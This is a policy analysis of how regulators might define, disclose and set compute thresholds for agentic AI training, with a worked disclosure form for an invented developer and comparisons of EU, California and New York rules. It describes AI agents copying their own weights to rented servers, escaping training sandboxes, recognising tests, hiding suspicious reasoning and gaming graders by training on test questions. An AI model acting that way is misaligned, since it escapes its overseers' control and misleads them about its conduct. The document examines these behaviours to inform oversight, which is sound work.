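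For example, suppose each sequence of actions has a risk score, where 0 or below means low risk and −1 or below means very low risk, and one more action can raise the score by at most 1. If every sequence of three actions scores −1 or less, then every sequence of four scores at most −1 + 1 = 0, so the regulator can allow four actions. It cannot yet allow five, because the worst sequence of four might score −0.2, and a fifth action could raise that to 0.8. Before raising the limit again, the regulator needs evidence that all sequences of four score −1 or less.

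In practice, nobody can observe such a score. The regulator sees only whether anything has gone wrong so far, and harm can happen all at once. For example, an agent might be allowed to search files, rent servers, copy data and start programs. In three steps, it finds its own weights, rents a server and copies the weights there. No harm has occurred yet, so the incident log is empty. The fourth step starts a copy of the agent that nobody controls. Each action is ordinary and every sequence of three has a clean record, but the induction fails at the fourth step. Osogami assumes that no single action can be catastrophic after a permitted sequence, and accepts that only empirical study can confirm this.

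That study would be enormous. With ten kinds of action, there are 10,000 sequences of four but 10²⁰ sequences of twenty, so testers could only sample the longer ones. If 1,000 sampled runs pass without a disaster, testers can be 95% confident that the chance of one is below about 0.3% per run. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million such runs. Even those could mislead testers, because, as Osogami points out, an agent might recognise tests or behave harmlessly until a preset date.

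The count is also easy to manipulate. Under Osogami's scheme, the developer or deployer describes the permitted actions and how to count them, and an authority reviews the submission. A developer could present a script of 500 commands as one action. Several agents could also share a task. Osogami would count their actions in a single graph, but has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

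He suggests counting mainly actions with a tangible effect on the outside world, so the rule would miss most agentic training, which takes place in sealed virtual machines. The rule would influence training indirectly, because a developer that could not deploy an agent for more than T steps would have less reason to train it on longer tasks, provided the limit also applied to internal deployment.

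### How the developer trains the model

A regulator could instead look at the training itself. Cohen makes a related suggestion, which is to estimate the resources and training regime that a dangerous agent would require. The relevant features of training are episode length, rewards for outcomes, and access to tools and a network.

An episode is one attempt at a task, from the start to the final score. Its length matters because an early action can earn credit for anything that happens before the end. Cohen used this to design an agent that works in a sealed room with one person, where the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may understand how it could affect the outside world, but nothing that happens there can change its reward, so it has no incentive to interfere. He concedes that such an agent would be inconvenient for some commercial uses. The design also assumes that the agent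 cares only about the reward for the current episode, which is again a claim about what it learned.

Episode length differs from the planning horizon, which "Agent Design Space" in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines as how far an agent looks into the future when deciding what to do. The developer sets the episode length and can report it, but the planning horizon is a property of the trained model that someone has to work out.

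The number of steps is a poor measure of a task's length. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) counts tic-tac-toe and Connect Four as very simple long-horizon tasks because a player has to think several moves ahead. A rule triggered by a handful of steps would therefore cover these games. The time a skilled person would need is a better measure, because a game of tic-tac-toe takes a minute regardless of the number of moves, and bundling commands into a script reduces the number of steps without shortening the task.

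Rewards for outcomes matter to the definition because they leave the model to find its own way to the result, and tools matter because they let it act on its choices. Network access is less useful for deciding whether the rule applies, because a model can learn to be an agent in a workspace with no outside connection. But a connection makes harm possible during training, so it is a good reason to require stricter precautions.

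These features are practical to use because the developer knows them before the run begins, but the developer can also rearrange them to avoid the rule. It might cut an eight-hour task into sixteen half-hour episodes, each starting where the last one stopped, or give small rewards for progress and claim that it does not reward outcomes. Liu and colleagues already restart failed attempts partway through, for sound technical reasons. A definition therefore has to cover the whole task and include rewards for progress.

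### The five cases compared

None of the three published proposals works through these cases, so the entries apply each definition as its wording suggests.

| Case | Design goal | Measured agency | Steps taken alone | Training features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated chatbot | Outside, if it aims only at the next reply | Probably low | Outside, since a person reads each reply | Outside |
| Single-answer mathematics | Probably outside | Unknown | Outside, since reasoning is not an outside action | Outside, unless a reward for outcomes is enough |
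| Eight-hour coding environment | Inside, if eight hours is "long" | Probably high | Inside when in use, if it passes the limit | Inside |
| Transcript copier | Unclear | Inside, if the copy scores high | Inside when in use, if it passes the limit | Outside, since there is no reward |
| Scaffolded predictor | Unclear, since the scaffold may supply the planning | Depends on the scaffold | Inside when in use, if it passes the limit | Outside |

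A rule that covered all reinforcement learning would wrongly include chatbots tuned on human ratings. Cohen classes these chatbots as reinforcement learners, though "just not very strong ones" because most of their ability comes from imitating human text.

If a reward for outcomes were enough to trigger the rule, it would wrongly cover training on mathematics. Some evidence supports leaving mathematics out. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues that planning takes more than reasoning well one step at a time, because a system that always takes the step that looks best commits too early. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes work on larger training environments that began because agents that reason well in small, well-defined settings do not automatically do so in large, changing ones. Some mathematical skill may still carry over to long tasks, so a regulator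 that exempts mathematics should periodically check whether models trained on it are getting better at those tasks.

The most serious case that a rule based on training features would miss is a system trained to copy another agent's transcripts. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, since he expects them never to direct their abilities towards radically superhuman activities. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) also expects an imitator to act mostly as the person it imitates would, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) sees no reason why pure imitation of people would lead to abilities beyond theirs. These arguments assume that the system is imitating a human. If it is instead imitating an agent trained on eight-hour tasks, the same reasoning suggests that a good copy will pursue long tasks too. Unless the rule also covers copying, one company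 could do the regulated training and others could reproduce the result without any duties.

If the rule is meant to cover every agent, the scaffolded predictor is also a false negative, but widening the rule to include it would bring in almost all language models.

Cohen expects his own definition to produce false positives. He is "not so optimistic" that anyone can draw an extremely tight boundary around the dangerous agents, but he thinks governments cannot safely wait until somebody can. He thinks better research on which agents would resist control would reduce the harm from false positives.

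### A working definition

Training features are the most practical basis for a rule on training, because a developer can report them in advance and an inspector can compare the report with the company's records. From here on, the training that a rule covers is post-training that meets all of these conditions:

1. The tasks would take a skilled person longer than a set time, and a task that the developer has divided into parts counts as one.
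2. The model chooses a series of actions and carries them out with tools, in a real or simulated workspace.
3. The developer rewards the model for completing the tasks or making progress on them, or trains it to copy rollouts from a model trained in that way.

The regulator has to choose the time limit because none of the proposals specifies one. Network access and signs of dangerous capability can make the duties stricter, but they don't affect whether the rule applies. The definition will still cover many harmless agents, which is a small burden if developers only have to describe their training environments but a large one if they have to stop training.

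## Requiring developers to disclose training environments and objectives

The working definition covers many harmless agents, so a disclosure rule based on it has to be easy to comply with. The disclosures also have to distinguish between training runs that pose different risks. A regulator would learn nothing from "The model learns to complete software tasks accurately", because that would be true of almost every coding agent.

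### The form

Nine fields cover most of what a regulator needs to know about a training run. The right-hand column shows how an invented developer, Northfield, might fill them in after training an agent for software and research.

| Field | What a regulator can learn from it | Northfield's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Whether the model learned from rewards, by copying another agent, or both | Copied 200,000 rollouts from Northfield's previous agent, then reinforcement learning |
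| Types of task | What work the developer is training for, and who built the environments | 50,000 tasks: 70% software, 20% office work, 10% AI research. Northfield built the research environments and bought the rest |
| Horizon | How long the model learns to work alone | Median task: 3 hours of a skilled person's time. Longest: 40 hours, in AI research |
| Tools and network access | What the model could affect during training | Terminal, editor and browser. No outside connection, except that research tasks download software through a filter |
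| Grader's rewards | Which behaviour training strengthens | Software: hidden tests pass. Office work: records end up correct. Research: a small model's test score improves. Long attempts lose points. No reward for consulting the user |
| Known cheating | Where the reward and the developer's intention came apart | In 2% of the 5,000 research rollouts that staff checked, the agent trained the small model on the test questions. Northfield moved the questions out of reach in week three |
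| Written reasoning | Whether the developer can still use the reasoning to spot cheating | Not graded for content, but counts towards length |
| Compute | How large the run was, and which tasks used most of it | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP: 45% software, 10% office work, 45% AI research |
| Incidents | Whether the model acted outside its environment | One. The agent used the download filter to reach an outside server. Northfield stopped the run for two days |

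The field on written reasoning refers to the reasoning that many models write out before they act, which developers search for signs of cheating. If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to leave it out and cheat anyway. Even Northfield's penalty for length has some influence on what the model writes.

AI research makes up only a tenth of Northfield's tasks but uses 45% of the compute, a difference that would not have shown up on a form that only counted tasks. It is also the work that Northfield kept in-house. Similar figures from several developers would help settle whether laboratories train agents mainly for their own use. The research tasks also have the longest horizon, are the only ones with an outside connection, and are where the known cheating occurred, so an inspector with a week should start with them.

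Customers could also use some of this information. Northfield did not reward its agent for consulting the user, and Sun and colleagues found that a model trained on task success alone became careless about users' preferences. A bank that knew how Northfield had trained its agent could test whether the agent asks before changing a payment record.

### How much detail, and when

A developer could describe its training as a whole, each kind of environment, each individual environment, or every rollout. The most detailed levels are unmanageable. A developer can buy half a million tasks for $1 billion, and an official who spent ten minutes reading about each one would need more than 40 years of full-time work.

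The most practical unit of disclosure is a family of environments that share the same kind of task, set of tools and type of grader. Northfield would describe each of its three families on the form and keep the code, the graders and a sample of rollouts for inspectors. One faulty grader can go unnoticed among thousands of sound ones in a family, so the developer should list separately any environment where it found cheating or had an incident.

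Northfield can complete every field before the run begins except the ones on cheating and incidents, though it will have to estimate compute. It could therefore file a plan at the start, report important changes and incidents within days, and file a final version at the end. It would not have to wait for permission after filing the plan, so it could start the run the same afternoon.

A deadline tied to release comes too late for a model that staff are already using inside the company. The RISE Act, a Senate bill that offered developers protection from some lawsuits in return for disclosure, allowed 30 days after release. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project had advised on the draft and tentatively endorsed it, thought 30 days could be too long in a crisis. He also pointed out that a company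 could keep its specifications secret by accepting liability. Companies with the most to hide would presumably be the most likely to do this, which is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory.

### Who reads it, and what happens if it is false

The regulator should get the whole form, and auditors need both the form and the records behind it. The public needs less, so a published version might give the types of task, their usual horizon, whether the developer rewarded the model's reasoning, and a summary of cheating and incidents. It could leave out how the graders work, because rivals could copy them and a future model might learn about them from its training data.

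Penalties have to be large enough to matter to companies of this size and target the right conduct. If Northfield risked a fine for admitting that its agent trained on the test questions, its easiest defence would be to stop checking rollouts. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sensibly proposes a disclosure scheme that penalises developers for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep required records. Developers would not be penalised for correcting their own errors in good faith, and a truthful disclosure would not by itself lead to a penalty.

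### What existing laws require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of training objectives. Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the training methods, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Providers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities on request, but the public does not see it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

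The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, turns Annex XI into a form. The form requires a general description of the training stages and repeats the phrase about what the model is designed to optimise for. Developers of the most capable models also commit to send the AI Office a safety report that covers how they trained the model. Northfield could meet the documentation duty by writing that it first trained the model to predict text and then rewarded it for completing software, office and research tasks. This description would be accurate but omit the horizon, the download filter and the test questions. The AI Office would have to ask further questions to learn about them.

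California's SB 53 works mainly by requiring developers to publish information. According to the full text in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report must include the languages the model supports, its intended uses, and summaries of the developer's risk assessments. It does not have to describe training environments or rewards. A developer can put the required information in a system card, the document companies usually publish with a new model, so a card can satisfy SB 53 without mentioning reinforcement learning.

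SB 53 covers models that are used only inside the company. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. They concern the risks of using a finished model, and a developer could write one without describing how it trained the model.

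The law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously hurting more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Northfield's agent reached an outside server without hurting anyone, so Northfield would probably have nothing to report unless the agent had deceived its staff. The same is probably true of the Claude models that, according to the news outlet CNA, hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

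The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. The law defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine can never exceed 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. The law could still reach training, because a developer commits a violation if it fails to follow its own published framework. If Northfield's framework said that staff would check a sample of rollouts for cheating, the attorney general could enforce that promise, which also gives Northfield a reason to promise little.

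New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* describes duties on transparency, safety and incident reporting, with civil penalties that the state's attorney general can enforce. As Mondaq outlines them, none of these duties requires developers to describe individual training environments. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of frontier models, which Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026) calls the first such state requirement. An auditor could ask for training records, but whether one does will depend on what the audit has to establish.

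| Rule | Who sees the information | Does it reach individual environments? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI, and code of practice | The AI Office, and national authorities on request | No, but the developer must describe what it trained the model to optimise for |
| California, SB 53 | The public; the state alone for internal use and incidents | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | The public and the state | Apparently not |
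| Illinois, SB 315 | An independent auditor as well | Only if the auditor asks about training |

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability. It finds only partial or vague alignment with them and raises the question of whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

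SB 53's defenders would reply that it was meant as a start. The law follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise. Public bodies check that evidence, which then informs later laws. Singer and colleagues say California still has to settle how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They also want the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Since they wrote the report, one contributor has joined the California office that receives these filings and another has joined Anthropic, so the report is well informed but not entirely independent.

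California would probably need a new law to add Northfield's nine fields to the transparency report. SB 53 has the Department of Technology recommend changes every year to the definitions of who and what the law covers, but not to the contents of the reports. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California can manage with new legislation because its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, while Congress can take years to update a law even when it broadly agrees on the need. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust what developers report. This flexibility is particularly important for training, because a field written for today's graders could soon be out of date.

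Congress may replace the state laws. Mondaq describes a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would impose transparency duties and audits and override state laws on AI development for three years. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would require public reports on new models and override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting.

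Another federal bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would address training more directly. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), it would direct companies to inform consumers and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about "model training mechanisms". The FTC would set the detailed requirements. It could interpret the phrase to include environments and rewards, or accept one sentence about reinforcement learning. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) notes that companies want a single federal standard to avoid following several states' rules.

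### Disclosing how much AI builds AI

*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published in October, describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the US government a closer view of AI's role in developing new models. The group's August blueprint details such a scheme, borrowing from the rules for listed companies, which file accounts every quarter and report major events in between. Developers of the largest models would report quarterly on how far they had automated their AI research, and also within four business days of discovering a material change.

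The main figures would be ones that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute used for autonomous work in each category of research. Developers' own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours that AI replaces, would only supplement them. This would improve on Anthropic's index of its own research, which outsiders cannot fully check. Compute can be compared between companies, although an agent that runs all night and achieves nothing would count for more than one that solves a problem in a minute.

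Each filing would also cover human review. ARI's test for meaningful oversight includes whether people can step in before an agent's output enters the company's wider research, and whether a supervisor can still assess each action given the volume and speed of the output. A supervisor who receives 400 changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The developer would have to report what share of autonomous outputs a person had examined, so it could not simply declare that humans remain in charge.

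The government would keep the filings confidential. Developers would publish summaries of only the safety, evaluation and oversight category, and the government would publish combined figures for the industry. ARI argues that disclosure should start early because human oversight shrinks as automation grows. It adds that companies now hold the evidence on whether AI will speed up its own development, and that they have reasons to keep it private.

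*When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports collecting such indicators more systematically but expects less from them. Experts disagree about whether automated research will accelerate progress or level off, and new data may not change their minds because they start from different assumptions about how research works. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also want the government and the public to have more information about this automation, though they are unsure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm. Their support suggests that people can favour disclosure without having decided whether to restrict training.

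ARI's scheme measures how much AI research is done by agents but would not show what developers reward agents for. Northfield could file an accurate report every quarter without mentioning the test questions. The easiest fix would be to attach the training form to the quarterly filing, at least for environments that train agents to do AI research.

### What developers publish anyway

Cursor's technical report on Composer 2 shows that a company can publish a good deal about its training and stay in business. The report describes the workspace, the rewards and the agent's unwanted behavior in enough detail that it would fill several rows of the disclosure form.

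OpenAI's account of its persistent model describes the incident but not the rewards behind it. Cursor provides information about the reward, and readers need both to judge whether the reward led to the incident. A mandatory disclosure form would make every developer report both.

Incidents also tend to come out late. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing between May and August 2026. In October, Jay Clayton, who heads President Trump's task force on AI, cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. The task force's recommendations are due by early February 2027. For now, according to CNA, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public unless there is a specific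 trigger, such as a data breach, an effect on investors or harm to consumers.

### How disclosure fails

Companies can meet a vague disclosure requirement without revealing much, and American companies' reports to investors are a discouraging precedent. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* cites figures showing that 60% of S&P 500 companies regard AI as a material risk, but only 40% disclose anything about it and 15% describe their board's oversight. The committee, which advises the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), called the disclosures "uneven and inconsistent". Those companies mostly buy AI rather than develop it, so the comparison with developers is loose, but it suggests that a regulator should specify what developers must disclose and ask for numbers wherever it can.

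*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly et al., 2025) proposes improving these reports with clearer guidance and a dedicated filing for AI incidents, and stopping large private firms from avoiding public reporting. It would focus disclosure on effects that are material to investors and leave out what it calls abstract capabilities. That focus may suit companies that use AI, but it suits training poorly, because an agent that learns to cheat its grader is unlikely to affect the developer's accounts until it has harmed a customer.

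Trade secrecy is a more serious objection. Laboratories already keep some environments in-house to protect their secrets, and a good grader may have taken months of work. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Kokotajlo's third worry about the RISE Act was that firms would redact too much.

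Most of this conflict disappears if the regulator gets the unredacted form and the public gets a redacted one. However, a government archive of every laboratory's training methods would attract spies, so the graders' code should stay with the developer for inspectors to read on site. Confidentiality also keeps outsiders from knowing whether the regulator acted on what it read, and combined figures for the industry, like those ARI proposes, would help only a little.

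A developer may also report no cheating because it checked very few rollouts. Northfield's 50,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each, produce 400,000 rollouts. If its staff read 300 at random and found no cheating, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1%, which could still mean up to about 4,000 rollouts with cheating. A developer that reports "none known" should therefore always state how many rollouts it checked and how it chose them.

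Even a complete and honest disclosure form describes the training objective, not what the model learned to pursue. The developer of the boat-racing program could have written "points scored in the game" under rewards, and nobody would have guessed that the boat would drive in circles. This limits any rule that relies on disclosure, and requiring more detail does not solve the problem.

The form still helps testers decide what to test. Given Northfield's entry on cheating, for example, they could leave the answers to a new task within the agent's reach and see whether it uses them. Disclosure also has an advantage over testing for very capable agents. Cohen and his co-authors fear that such an agent will behave well whenever it recognises a test, but the agent cannot change which tasks its developer chose or what the grader rewarded. That advantage weakens if agents start to write the environments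 and compile the records themselves, which makes ARI's figures on human review more important.

### Evidence that transparency changes conduct

There is little evidence yet that these laws have changed how developers train agents. California's SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and New York's law has not taken effect. Singer and colleagues reasonably present SB 53 as an experiment that can supply evidence for federal policy.

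A simple comparison of developers before and after SB 53 would overstate the law's effect. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, although not all reported consistently or in enough detail. Comparing states would not work either, because the same few companies sell their models in California and New York. There are also too few developers near the $500 million revenue line to reliably compare those just above it with those just below.

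The regulator could more easily measure how publishing training forms affects developers if it collected the first year's forms before publishing any. It could then see whether, once others could read their answers, developers began to check more rollouts, close outside connections or reward agents for consulting users. If the answers stayed the same, publication would have done little to change training, though the forms would still have given the regulator information for stricter rules.

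## Setting compute thresholds for agentic training

A disclosure form takes little work to fill in, so a regulator can ask for one from many developers. Heavier duties, such as producing safety evidence before a run, need a threshold that separates large runs from small ones. Lawmakers have mostly set that threshold in FLOP (floating-point operations), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs during training.

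### Why regulators count computation

Regulators care about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that until the model exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty with compute thresholds in FLOP. MIRI would prefer to limit abilities directly, but it argues that by the time anyone can test a model for a dangerous ability, it may be too late to contain it.

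Developers can estimate compute much earlier, because they have to reserve the chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore say that a developer should estimate its total compute before the large pretraining run begins, with an error of up to 30% allowed. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the EU's threshold. Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number, although the Commission accepts that it is an imperfect proxy for capabilities.

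Compute is harder to estimate in advance for agentic training. Bengio and colleagues describe developers as alternating between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so a developer may not know at the start how long reinforcement learning will last. Applying a threshold to agentic training therefore requires a running total of compute as well as a forecast. The Commission already expects developers below its threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout a model's life.

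Compute also doesn't measure what a model is learning, so the working definition has to specify which training counts before a threshold can limit the amount.

### Counting a reinforcement learning run

Two quantities give a good estimate of the compute used in reinforcement learning: N, the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and T, the total number of tokens in the rollouts. A model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to read or write one token, so generating the rollouts takes about 2NT operations. To learn from them, the developer's computers pass the rollouts through the model again and then work backwards to find how each parameter should change. The forward pass takes about 2NT operations and the backward pass takes twice as many, so one round of training on the rollouts takes about 6NT.

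Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 million rollouts of 50,000 tokens each:

- Tokens: T = 10⁷ × 5 × 10⁴ = 5 × 10¹¹
- Generating the rollouts: 2NT = 2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹¹ = 1 × 10²³ FLOP
- Training on them once: 6NT = 3 × 10²³ FLOP
- Total: 8NT = 4 × 10²³ FLOP

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the same factor of eight. It adds another 2NT if the developer also runs a reference copy of the model, which some methods use to limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. The example's total would then be 5 × 10²³. Without a reference copy but with two rounds of training on each rollout, it would be 7 × 10²³.

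N should include only active parameters because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion per token, counting all of them would overstate the compute tenfold. The formula omits some computation that grows with the length of the text, so its figures are slightly low for long rollouts.

An ordinary company could easily afford a run of this size. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour to rent and achieves 5% to 20% of its peak speed in reinforcement learning. On those assumptions, renting chips for the example run would cost about $0.8 million to $7 million. A thousand chips of the type Epoch uses, running at 10% of peak speed, would finish the run in about 47 days.

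With the same figures, an inspector could overestimate compute by assuming the wrong utilisation. The Commission lets developers estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. Epoch assumes higher utilisation for pretraining, between 15% and 35%, than for training that involves generating rollouts, which uses chips less efficiently. An inspector who saw a thousand chips running for 47 days and assumed 25% would infer 10²⁴ FLOP, two and a half times the true figure.

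Developers and regulators also have to agree on what belongs in the total. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), which studies training on mathematics, divides the compute into generating rollouts, updating the model and evaluating rewards. It argues that a total alone leaves too much unspecified. If a second model with 100 billion active parameters read and graded every rollout in the example, it would add another 10²³ FLOP.

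The choice matters most when a developer discards many rollouts. Suppose the developer in the example trained on only the best tenth of its rollouts. Generation would still take 10²³ FLOP, but training would take only 3 × 10²², for a total of 1.3 × 10²³. A rule that counted only the updates to the model would leave out more than three-quarters of the compute.

### What the existing thresholds count

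The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developers of such models have extra duties. The general rule for counting compute in the Commission's guidelines covers reinforcement learning, although the counting instructions don't mention it. Under that rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private training data that they later discard. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100. By the same logic, developers should also count the compute used for failed rollouts in reinforcement learning.

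The guidelines also do not require developers to count the compute they use to train a separate reward model, to test the finished model, or to train a larger model whose outputs they copy. Developers can leave out experiments that help only through what humans learn from them. It is unclear how this exception would apply if AI agents ran the experiments and used the results to design the next training run.

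California's SB 53 explicitly counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to the text published by AGORA. A company can come under the law as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use that much compute. It is less clear whether the original run counts toward the threshold for a company that further trains a model another company pretrained. The definition of a frontier model includes the original run, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use".

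Both laws set a threshold for total compute. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have added one for post-training. According to a California State Assembly analysis, this separate threshold would have applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

MIRI's draft treaty also sets a separate limit for post-training, but a far lower one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have governments prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. MIRI's later *Summary* repeats all three figures.

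To compare these rules, assume the model in the example was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens. By the 6NT formula, pretraining took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the total after reinforcement learning is 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What it applies to | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | All training of the model | Below, at 64% |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | All training of the model | Below, at 6.4% |
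| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10²⁵ | Fine-tuning of a covered model | Below, at 1.3% |
| MIRI, prohibition on training | 10²⁴ | Each training run | Pretraining exceeds it six times over |
| MIRI, prohibition on post-training | 10²³ | Each post-training run | Exceeds it four times over |
| MIRI, monitoring | 10²² | Each training run | Exceeds it 40 times over |

The reinforcement learning in this example uses compute equal to only 4% of the EU threshold and 0.4% of California's. It would put a model over the EU threshold only if pretraining had already used at least 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A total-compute threshold therefore mostly measures the size of the pretraining run. That makes it a poor way to identify agents, because two models with the same pretraining can have very different amounts of agentic training.

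The problem is worse for companies like Cursor that train somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. In the example, that threshold would be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times what the reinforcement learning used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as a high threshold that will exempt most people who adapt models. Exempting a company that adjusts a chatbot's tone makes sense, but the threshold also exempts companies that turn a chatbot into an agent.

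Scher and colleagues say MIRI's separate limit on post-training is meant to deal with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall those weights, but they could stop anyone from making large changes to the models. The treaty's wording is broader and covers any training after pretraining, including for new models. A new model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP of pretraining and 2 × 10²³ FLOP of agentic training would stay within the overall limit but exceed the post-training limit.

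### How much of frontier training is reinforcement learning

There is no solid public estimate of how much frontier training compute goes to reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis describes the laboratories as intensely focused on increasing it, which suggests that the share is growing but does not show how large it is. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) claims that post-training now uses more compute than pretraining at frontier laboratories. Its most specific evidence is Cursor's disclosure that reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5, an earlier version of its coding agent, used more compute than pretraining the base model. Digital Applied is a consultancy repeating another company's statement, and one coding agent is weak evidence about the largest models.

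Controlled experiments give some idea of what share of training compute would be efficient to use for reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fixed the total compute and compared results when reinforcement learning started at different points in pretraining. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Reinforcement learning helped more than further pretraining only once the model was stronger. However, frontier models are thousands of times larger, and larger models in the same experiments gained little on one measure, which allowed 16 attempts at each problem.

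If those shares held for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, its reinforcement learning would use between 5 × 10²⁴ and 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the lower figure is 50 times MIRI's limit on post-training, but only the upper one would have reached SB 1047's threshold. Without better data, a regulator could easily set a post-training threshold that covers either every frontier model or hardly any.

Epoch AI estimated spending at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs used a minority of each company's research and development compute. A developer might try dozens of reward schemes on small models before training the model it releases. Those experiments may improve the final agent considerably, but most would not count toward its compute total under the EU's rules.

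### Algorithmic progress

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and adds that newer data point to a much faster rate. After two years, a fixed limit would allow nine times as much effective training if the annual rate is threefold, and 36 times as much if it is sixfold.

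The effect on the worked example, which used 4 × 10²³ FLOP, would look like this:

| FLOP needed for the same result | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 1.3 × 10²³ | 6.7 × 10²² |
| After two years | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²² |

MIRI's treaty would prohibit this run today. At the slower rate of progress, it would permit an equivalent run with monitoring after about 15 months. At the faster rate, it would do so after nine months, and after two years an equivalent run would barely need monitoring.

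These rates may not apply to reinforcement learning. In an analysis of the cost of running models, Epoch AI warns that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, but it thinks efficiency has probably improved substantially since OpenAI's o1 and o3, two early reasoning models. Developers have had less time to optimise agentic training than pretraining, so its efficiency may be improving faster.

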